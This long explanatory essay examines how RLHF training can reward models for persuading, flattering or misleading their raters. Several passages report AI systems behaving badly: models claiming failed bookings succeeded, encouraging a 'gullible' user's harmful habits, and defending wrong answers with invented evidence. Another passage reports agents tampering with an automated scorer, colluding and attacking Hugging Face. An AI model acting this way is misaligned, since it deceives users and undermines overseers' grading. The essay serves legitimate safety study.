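In human-in-the-loop approval, a supervisor scores each action before the agent carries it out. A rater who reads a draft email before anyone sends it is in roughly the same position. But the text of a chat reply is the whole action, so the rater can't judge it without being exposed to any persuasion it contains.

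### Why comparisons remove a rater's mood

The condition on equal corruption holds better than one might expect, because raters compare responses instead of scoring each one alone. For each pair, OpenAI's reward model learns by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other response and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose the contractor's impression of each response is its true quality $q$ plus an offset $c$ for a good mood. The comparison then depends on

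$$(q_w+c)-(q_l+c)=q_w-q_l$$

A good mood raises the contractor's opinion of all nine responses by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Comparison therefore protects against this offset better than decoupled policy gradients, which cancel it only on average over many queries. Both are vulnerable to a response that persuades the contractor it deserves extra credit, because the offset then applies to that response alone and doesn't cancel.

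The protection also depends on the contractor judging all the responses in the same state of mind. But the nine responses are read one at a time, so an early one can affect how the contractor judges the later ones.

### How accurate the approval was

Chat training falls furthest short on the accuracy of its judges. Uesato and colleagues assume a judge who can foresee an action's long-run effects, but OpenAI's contractors knew little about what happened after a response. For a time, they had to say whether each response was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

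OpenAI also trained on a somewhat different standard from the one it cared about. When a customer's request conflicted with other aims, training gave priority to helpfulness. In the final evaluations, the researchers asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which mattered more to OpenAI. The researchers said building this priority into training would require difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

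Even the standard that raters used was hard to apply consistently. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that graders differed on 20–30% of the preference data, usually when the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure.

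Agreement between raters is only a rough guide to accuracy, because raters can make the same mistake. Anthropic had told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A model trained on such choices learns that including a link is rewarded, whether or not the link works.

Nvidia addresses some of these problems by recruiting specialists, allowing web searches and collecting several opinions. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. That score somewhat overstates how much the raters agreed, because the team had already discarded outlying judgments and samples with large disagreements.

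The reward model adds errors of its own. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices correctly 63% of the time on Meta's own test data. Its accuracy was 81% when the annotator had found one response significantly better, and little better than chance when the two were nearly equal. Errors on close calls probably matter less, but some reward models were confidently wrong. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test question about how US presidential elections work, and their reward models scored an authoritative-sounding response with the wrong number of electors much higher than one that admitted ignorance.

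Separating the rater from the user can't correct mistakes like these. A contractor who has never met the user may also know less than the user about what the request meant, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

### How one round can influence the next

Developers have good reason not to keep a reward model fixed for long. According to *Llama 2*, its accuracy can fall quickly once the chat model starts writing responses unlike those the raters judged. Anthropic's latest reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on responses from its earliest models, but only 67% of the time on those from its newest. New ratings help the reward model keep up, but they also open a path that the diagram of a single round leaves out:

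response in round 1 → raters' standards → ratings in round 2 → reward model in round 2 → scores in round 2

Raters' standards can change if the same people keep reading a model's output. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, and the company continued to work with a selected group. When measured differences between models were later smaller than in an earlier study, Anthropic's researchers suggested that the workers' expectations might have changed after long exposure to better models. They also offered other explanations, including a change in who the workers were, so this is only weak evidence that a model's outputs changed its raters' standards.

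Training gives a response no credit for shifting the raters' future standards. The round 1 reward model scores each round 1 response, and training on that response ends before anyone collects the next ratings. Anthropic also trained a new model for each round instead of continuing with the old one. The round 2 scores are therefore not utility nodes for a round 1 response, so training creates no control incentive over the raters' future standards.

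Raters can still drift as a side effect. Suppose a frank reply scores 6, while a flattering reply scores

$$5+2f$$

where $f$ is the share of flattering replies that the raters read in the previous round. (The numbers are invented.) If $f$ is 0.3, flattery scores 5.6, so training makes it rarer, and the raters become less used to it. If $f$ is 0.6, flattery scores 6.2, so training makes it more common, and the raters like it even more in the next round. The direction changes at $f=0.5$, a threshold like the one for self-aggrandizing actions under decoupled approval.

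A learner that received credit for later rounds would have a reason to push the share above one half. Starting from a share of 0.3, it could accept a loss of 0.4 on each flattering reply until the raters' tastes changed, after which flattery could score up to 7. RLHF doesn't reward taking those early losses. When the share is below one half, RLHF pushes it down, though it can make existing flattery worse once the share is above that.

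Changing the raters between rounds should weaken this loop, because the model hasn't affected the new raters' standards. A recipe like *Rufus-Air*, which collects no new ratings, breaks the loop entirely, but it still passes on whatever preferences the public reward model had already learned.

### When choosing between models restores the incentive

Even if every training step is short-sighted, the surrounding procedure may not be. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a behavior would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as though it wouldn't. Changing the training procedure can *reveal* the incentive, so that the learner starts to act on it.

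They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that maximizes only the present reward should defect every time, even though cooperating would bring more reward over time. An assistant would face the same choice if flattery lowered today's rating slightly but made tomorrow's rater more generous.

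Short-sighted policy-gradient learners defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. Many learners now cooperated. Each learner's own training still pushed it toward defecting, but the copying favored cooperators, because at the moment of comparison a learner that always cooperates earns 0, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

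The effect was stronger with more learners and more frequent copying. It appeared even with copying after every step, apparently because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is already receiving the benefit.

In another test, Q-learning without an outer loop kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though its discount factor was zero, which gave future rewards no weight. The agent's present and previous moves tended to match, which distorted its estimates, much as confounding distorted uncorrected decoupled Q-learning. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. The chat pipelines described above mainly used policy gradients, for which the problem appeared only when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop.

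A company could create an outer loop by choosing which model to release. Suppose strangers give model A an average of 6.0 per reply and model B an average of 5.9. After a month, B's users have become more generous and rate it 7, while A's users still give it 6. Training on the strangers' ratings would slightly favor A's habits, but a company that compared the users' ratings would release B. This could happen even if the model planned nothing and nobody at the company wanted manipulative models.

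The documented comparisons relied on other judges. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose the starting model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic showed its workers several model versions at once and recorded which they preferred. *Command A* (2025), a report by the company Cohere on one of its models, uses annotators' preferences to compare an earlier version with the final candidate. Hired annotators are less exposed to a model's long-run influence than regular users are, but Anthropic's workers had been chatting with the models they compared, so their preferences could reflect some of that influence.

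A company that chooses among a few candidates at long intervals probably also selects less strongly than Krueger and colleagues' simulation did. But a single choice can still have a large effect if one candidate already influences its users much more than the others do.

### Whether the conditions explain how chat models behaved

The claim that chat training roughly met the conditions on separate raters, single-response credit and a fixed reward function is separate from the claim that these conditions kept chat models from learning to manipulate people over many messages. The second claim depends on the models mostly not having learned to do this. The InstructGPT evaluation measured how well people liked the responses, along with properties such as truthfulness and toxicity, but did not test for manipulation over many messages.

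One of at least three rival explanations is that the models' behavior came mainly from pretraining on human text and from the example answers they imitated afterwards. Reinforcement learning may then have done little more than make some existing behaviors more common. Anthropic's researchers found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. They took this as a sign that most of the training made only small changes, perhaps similar to picking the best of several answers from the original model. If so, a model that rarely planned long manipulations before reinforcement learning would still have rarely planned them afterwards. But human writing includes plenty of flattery and salesmanship, so the model's behavior would also depend heavily on which of these habits the example answers encouraged.

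Another is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which OpenAI and Meta used to limit exploitation of the reward model. Anthropic's penalty was too small to explain much. It was 0.001 times the measure of drift, which typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. On Anthropic's scale, scoring 0.1 higher than another response raises the predicted chance that a worker prefers it from 50% to about 52.5%. Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A larger penalty may have mattered elsewhere, but it would have discouraged all unfamiliar behavior, not manipulation in particular.

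The remaining explanation is limited ability. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance. In their simulated recommender, selection among learners increased the drift in users' interests only when the learners predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. InstructGPT made up information in about 21% of its responses to tasks that required it to stick to a given text. A model that unreliable may have been poor at influencing someone over a long conversation.

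An experiment that separates these explanations has to hold the model's starting point and ability fixed while changing how training assigns credit. *MONA* did this in tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the two-step hacks appeared only when training passed the second step's reward back to the first. This is good evidence that credit for later scores can by itself determine whether a model learns such hacks, although the tasks had only two steps and involved no human rater. Training on users' own ratings is a more direct test for chat.

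The explanations can also all be true at once. As long as training gave models no credit for long-run influence, it put little pressure on them to seek it, so pretraining, penalties and limited ability had little to counteract. The strength of these three factors matters more when training gives that credit again.

### Agents that can reach their grader

In the classic chat pipeline, each episode ends when the reward model scores the response, and the response cannot alter the reward model. An agent working for hours on a computer network can take many actions before anyone scores it, and some of those actions may affect the scoring system.

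METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents acted when they had such opportunities during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and they worked together to do so, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to find out how the scorer worked.

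The incident makes it hard to rely on pretraining as a general safeguard, since these agents also began as models of human text. It is consistent with the view that earlier chat models lacked the ability and access to tamper. But the agents differed from those models in skill, tools, number of steps and training, so the incident doesn't show which difference mattered most. It took place in an evaluation, and the agents' behavior doesn't show whether earlier training had rewarded them for similar tampering.

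## How a response can still sway a separate rater

Using a separate rater leaves one way for a response to influence its rating, because the rater still has to read it. A fabricated statistic can mislead the rater as easily as it can mislead the person who asked.

### Persuasion in the notation of decoupled approval

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the score a rater would give response $k$ if they had unlimited time and could check every fact. Let $b(s,k)$ be the amount by which reading $k$ under ordinary conditions pushes their score away from that. The learning algorithm then receives

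$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}+b(s,k)$$

The offset $c_{s'}$ comes from the action the agent took, and it cancels on average, as Uesato and colleagues proved. The new term depends on the query, which their assumption about corruption rules out. With $g(k)$ again standing for the gradient that makes $k$ more likely, its contribution to the average update is

$$\mathbb E[b(s,k)\,g(k)]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{k\sim\pi_\theta}[b(s,k)]$$

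This direction makes responses more persuasive than their quality justifies. The formula doesn't include the taken action, so drawing that action separately makes no difference.

Self-aggrandizing actions are a milder case, because they earn their bonus only when the agent both takes them and asks about them, so a rare one can stay rare. A persuasive response gets its bonus every time someone reads it. Suppose an honest answer deserves a 6, and a wrong one deserves a 4 but reads like a 7. The wrong answer wins by 7 to 6 however seldom the model writes it. (The numbers are invented.)

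One could instead define $\delta$ as the rater's opinion after reading the response, though this would not change what the model learns. There would then be no corruption and the theorem would hold, but the assumption that the rater's opinion is worth following would fail.

### Why a path-specific objective can't remove it

A path-specific objective scores a response as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have after some default response. Suppose the designers treat the rater's beliefs $\mathbf Z$ as delicate, including beliefs about whether the response is correct. The rating is a function $f$ of those beliefs, since the rater has nothing else to go on. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, the score of response $a$ with default $\bar a$ becomes

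$$\mathcal U_{\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\,a}=f(\mathbf Z_{\bar a})$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $a$, so every response gets the same score. This gives the model no incentive to mislead the rater or to be right.

The designers could protect only some of the rater's beliefs, such as general standards, and let the response change the rater's opinion of the response itself. That would stop a reply from raising its score by arguing that good assistants give compliments, but it wouldn't stop the fabricated statistic, which works by changing the rater's opinion of the response. To block false statistics and allow true ones, the designers would have to know which are which, and in that case they would have little need for the rater.

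### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this with real people. In one task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The 35 readers and 10 programmers earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

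For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare replies to their own prompts, so the raters were the users in the conversation. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

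| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages and slightly more time than before on the programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either. After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators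 wrote.

For a while, other researchers cited this as a natural example of RLHF teaching deception. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) then examined the code and found that the model had received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't received the passage at all. Without the necessary information, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models had no basis for checking its answers, so training could only teach the model to sound right.

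A rerun of the Chatbot Arena version used a newer model, written reasoning before the answer, and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. With the new model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, and some other change, perhaps the newer model, also mattered.

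This replication covers only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, shortening affected only about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task. Wen and colleagues replied in the critique's online version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many training set-ups shorten their inputs and that real raters can't check long documents in a few minutes.

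The second point is partly convincing, since a rater with three minutes to read 5,000 tokens can't take in the whole text either. The first is weaker, because developers who noticed that their model couldn't see the question's source would normally fix it. The passage experiments therefore support the claim that training rewards persuasion when the model can't find the answer and its judge can't check it, which is narrower than the paper's claim. They are poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

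### Raters who see only part of what happened

Judges who can't check are likely to become more common as assistants do more of their work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that RLHF can then go wrong in two ways. The core of the argument is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its value as raters judge it from what they see. Let $O(\pi)$ be how much they overrate its behavior on average, and $U(\pi)$ how much they underrate it:

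$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+O(\pi)-U(\pi)$$

Training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the truly best policy $\pi^*$ has a higher $J$, then $\hat\pi$ must make up the difference through the raters' errors:

$$O(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)>O(\pi^*)-U(\pi^*)$$

Either raters overrate $\hat\pi$ more than they would overrate $\pi^*$, or they underrate $\hat\pi$ less than they would underrate $\pi^*$. The first is deception. For example, an assistant reports that it booked a table when the booking failed. The paper calls the second *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to make its good work visible. It might book the table and then spend its remaining time compiling proof, when the user would rather it had also booked a taxi.

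The proof applies even to raters who draw the best possible conclusions from what they see, because they can still overrate particular cases. Developers could try to correct for this by modeling what each rater saw and believed, then working out what the ratings imply about the AI's full behavior. This method improved results in proof-of-concept experiments, but it requires an at least roughly accurate model of the raters' beliefs.

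### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a simpler case, since the rater can often see everything relevant and still prefer the wrong response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how public reward models score responses that agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user tentatively suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

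Their theory shows what this does to the trained model. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees with the mistake, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. When training changes the model only slightly, the chance of agreeing changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. With $\beta=1$ and a gap of 0.2, a model that agrees 30% of the time would agree about 4 percentage points more often. A model that agrees 2% of the time would move by only about 0.4 points, so a model that is already sure of its facts has much less to lose.

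The researchers sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*. Larger samples made the chosen response more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

Raters might favor agreement because they share the user's misconception, or because they find the agreeable response kinder even though they know better. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate raters weakens the first cause, since a stranger is less likely to hold the same false belief as the user. It would do little about the second. They didn't test this or compare reward models by who had supplied the ratings, so the 30–40% figure doesn't measure how much sycophancy separate raters teach. It does show that a model with no stake in the conversation often still rewards agreement.

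They also derive the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty requires a detector that can identify when the user is wrong and when a response agrees. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

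### A bias that travels with quality

A rater can judge every response correctly and still pass on a bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by training a model to link response quality with mentions of "AI". When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst of each four became a training pair.

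In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When human raters followed the same procedure, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. Yet when two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The comparisons recorded which response won but not why, so the reward model learned to favor the word as well as the quality. It scored the "AI" version of otherwise similar responses higher 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

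Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine more troubling habits, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and talk of self-preservation. The amplification didn't require the trigger phrase. When the researchers kept the best of 16 responses, a model that linked "AI" to quality on all prompts went from mentioning it in 45.4% of responses to 97.2%.

Taking the scores from a separate model didn't solve the problem. Four public reward models still raised the bias rate in best-of-N sampling, even though all of them preferred responses without "AI" when the content was similar. They picked the better responses, which also carried the bias. A recipe such as *Rufus-Air*, which relies on a public reward model, would have the same weakness if its starting model had this link between quality and bias. Biased comparisons from the tampering model also passed some of the bias to models without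 the link.

None of this requires an incentive in the sense used in the causal diagrams. The model doesn't get more reward by linking the bias to quality, and it doesn't plan ahead. The link exists before RLHF begins, and RLHF strengthens it. The researchers built the link on purpose, so their experiment is a different kind of evidence from Wen and colleagues' study. Whether ordinary training produces similar links is an open question, although Hahm and colleagues point out that someone who can manipulate training data could create one deliberately.

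Each attempted fix had a drawback. Two reward models designed to resist misleading features kept the bias rate to at most 59% and 67%, but the resulting responses beat the starting model's only 64% and 70% of the time. A third method reached a win rate above 90%, though every response had the bias. Collecting new comparisons over five rounds eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but also slowed the improvement in quality. The bias didn't grow when the biased and unbiased responses were about equally good, so comparing responses of similar quality might help. However, developers would first have to suspect a particular bias to know which responses to match.

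### Showing raters what happened next

Much of a rater's error comes from guessing how advice will turn out, because the advice itself shapes the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters see the outcome before they score. Exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so they use a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result.

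Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after reading the response, $s$ the state of the world, and $V(s,z)$ the value of what follows. Without hindsight, the rater in effect reports the first of these quantities, and with hindsight the second:

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[V(s,z)\right]\qquad\qquad \mathbb E_{s\sim P_W}\left[V(s,z)\right]$$

In the first, the rater's beliefs $b$ about the world depend on $z$, so a response can raise its score by making the world look better than it is. In the second, those beliefs come from the simulator $P_W$, which doesn't take the response as input. The response still affects the value through the user's decisions, as advice should.

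The main test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. A language model played both the customer and the judge during training. Training with immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed the customer's real benefit below zero. In one case, the assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

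Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. They scored "real benefit" as −1 for a product that fails the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
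| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most relevant to rater separation. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, and a separate rater who read the transcript without the product list could not have told the assistants apart any better.

*MONA* accepts that hindsight addresses sycophancy within one response, but objects that it brings back the multi-step route, as in the paper's loan experiment with a frozen model. For AI much more capable than people, the paper argues that it is safer to have judges predict consequences and to deal with misleading single responses by other means.

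The two experiments don't contradict each other. In the shop, the designers wanted the product to meet the customer's requirement, and the outcome measured whether it did. In the loan task, a "correct" decision was discriminatory, so the outcome only showed the judge how well the hack had worked. Hindsight is therefore a good remedy when a trustworthy outcome arrives soon after the response, but it is much riskier when a bad plan can produce outcomes that look good, and long-running tasks offer more chances for that.

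Simulation adds a smaller weakness because the assistant can exploit a fixed error in the simulator, although Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do no harm to incentives, since the response can't change them. If the simulator wrongly assumes that one brand always delivers 8K, the assistant will learn to recommend that brand. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

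### Helping the judge

The MONA researchers instead favor *scalable oversight*, which gives judges tools to assess work they couldn't assess alone. An AI system might critique the response, split the task into smaller parts, generate tests, or argue against another AI system in front of the judge. The judge still scores the response on its apparent merits, so later outcomes don't affect the score.

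This keeps the protection against multi-step hacks, but there is less evidence that it stops persuasion. Wen and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024 and found that most of the studies hadn't tested them on errors that mislead people. The programmers in their own study could run tests, which is a simple form of help, but the trained model's wrong programs passed those tests. Help can also come from the model being trained, but *MONA* warns that letting an agent explain its action before the judge scores it can make single-step hacking more likely.

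Assistance also takes time. Three to five people with no time limit settled the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' passage questions, while the evaluators had three minutes each. A developer who used the slower standard for every comparison would collect far fewer comparisons and have to rely more on a reward model for the rest.

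## What happens when users' own ratings become the reward

Some developers have begun to train chatbots on ratings from the people who use them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this is appealing because the ratings cost the company nothing, fit its commercial interest in satisfied users, and could help a model adapt to each person. This training also makes the user in the conversation the rater again, so it is the closest thing to an experiment on removing rater separation.

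### Four kinds of simulated conversation

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the 1/16 of conversations with the highest average ratings and a thumbs-down to the 1/16 with the lowest. They trained the model toward the replies in the first group and away from those in the second, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

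| Setting | Model replies | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to a drug | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their ideology | To agree with even the most extreme views |
| Booking help | 2 | Replies that didn't mention errors | To claim that failed bookings had worked, ignore the error, or talk users out of booking |
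| Action advice | 2 | Replies that left them feeling good, as the harmful action also did | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |

In the booking setting, a user asked for a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The reservation system returned an error, but the trained model congratulated the couple on their reservation. In the action-advice setting, the model told a simulated transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the model replied with similar enthusiasm.

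Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in action advice. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting 2% of users

The researchers repeated the therapy chatbot setting with a mixed population, since not all users want encouragement in a bad habit. The model received notes hinting whether each user was independent or gullible. Independent users gave high ratings when the model talked them out of the habit, while gullible users did so when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them in the habit while treating everyone else properly.

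In one example, a chef named Mateo admits to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises his honesty and offers to explore the causes of his anger. But when they describe him as gullible, it blames his family and staff and tells him to assert his dominance.

The researchers' online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, reports that the harm to gullible users hardly depended on how common they were. It suggests that the number of examples from gullible users may matter more than their share, and a popular chatbot would have many such examples even if only 2% of its users were gullible.

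In follow-up tests where half the users were gullible, the model learned to identify them even by an unrelated cue, a favorite color. When all users began with identical messages, the model had to infer who was gullible from the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of its conversations with gullible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

An example with invented numbers shows why a separate rater would help here. Suppose a frank reply earns 8 from an independent user and 4 from a gullible one, while a validating reply earns 2 and 9. Being frank with everyone earns an average of

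$$0.98\times 8+0.02\times 4=7.92$$

Validating only the gullible users raises the average to 8.02. A company that watches average ratings could easily miss a gain of 0.1, but training still pushes toward it. If randomly chosen strangers from the same population rated the gullible users' conversations instead, 98% would prefer the frank reply, and targeting gullible users would no longer increase the reward.

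Williams and colleagues similarly argue that the model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did, are an exception.

### Safeguards that partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing in standard safety data, including Anthropic's comparisons. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, but it did improve the model's score on a public test of whether a user's stated opinion sways its answers. The original model scored 0.14 on that test, where lower is better. Therapy training with only gullible users raised the score to 0.21. With safety data mixed in, the score fell to 0.06, although the model still encouraged harmful habits. The model that targeted 2% of users scored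 0.13, about the same as the original model, so the test would not have revealed the problem.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. None of the four versions of this veto worked best in every setting. In booking help, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When a ticket search failed for a user who had worried about subtitles at a film festival, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

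The veto failed for two reasons. In booking help and action advice, GPT-4o-mini often missed subtle steering, even though it had been told in the booking task that hiding an error counted as deception. In therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Those conversations were still ranked by users' ratings, and the slightly worse replies presumably ranked higher. An independent reader with a veto is therefore a weaker safeguard than an independent rater, because the user still decides which of the remaining replies the model should imitate.

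### Who rated, and how well

These experiments don't show that letting users rate replies caused the harm, because the researchers wrote the users' standards into the instructions for the models that did the rating. In the overspending version of therapy talk, for example, they told the model rating on behalf of a gullible user that this user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. A paid stranger given the same instruction would have rewarded the same replies.

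In the mixed population, both groups of users rated their own conversations, but the model behaved well with the independent users. The difference between harmful and harmless behavior therefore came from the standard each group applied.

Two of the settings also give the model no chance to prepare a user for later ratings, because it replies only once. What it learned there was a single-step hack. The two-reply settings do open the longer route, because the researchers selected whole conversations by their average rating:

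$$\bar r=\tfrac12\,(r_1+r_2)$$

A first reply with a low $r_1$ can still become a positive example if it leads to a high $r_2$. In action advice, the first reply could do this by persuading the user to do something that improved the user's mood. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps were unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the study provides little evidence about sustained attempts to influence users.

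Williams and colleagues call their finding "feedback gaming" because the model exploits flaws in users' judgment but makes no lasting change to their values. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. Their argument depends on the narrower claim that some real users probably reward harmful replies, and that a model can learn to identify those users during training.

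### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

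Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

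OpenAI put only part of the blame on the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes may have caused the problem. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI published no test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

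Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though not broadly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

The episode also involved the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about. Users' ratings helped train the model, and users' reactions then helped decide whether to release it, so the release decision had the same weakness as the training.

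OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret flattery. But if training rewards a reply for the user's satisfaction weeks later, the model can also gain by changing what satisfies the user, which short-sighted training blocks.

### Training on hearts

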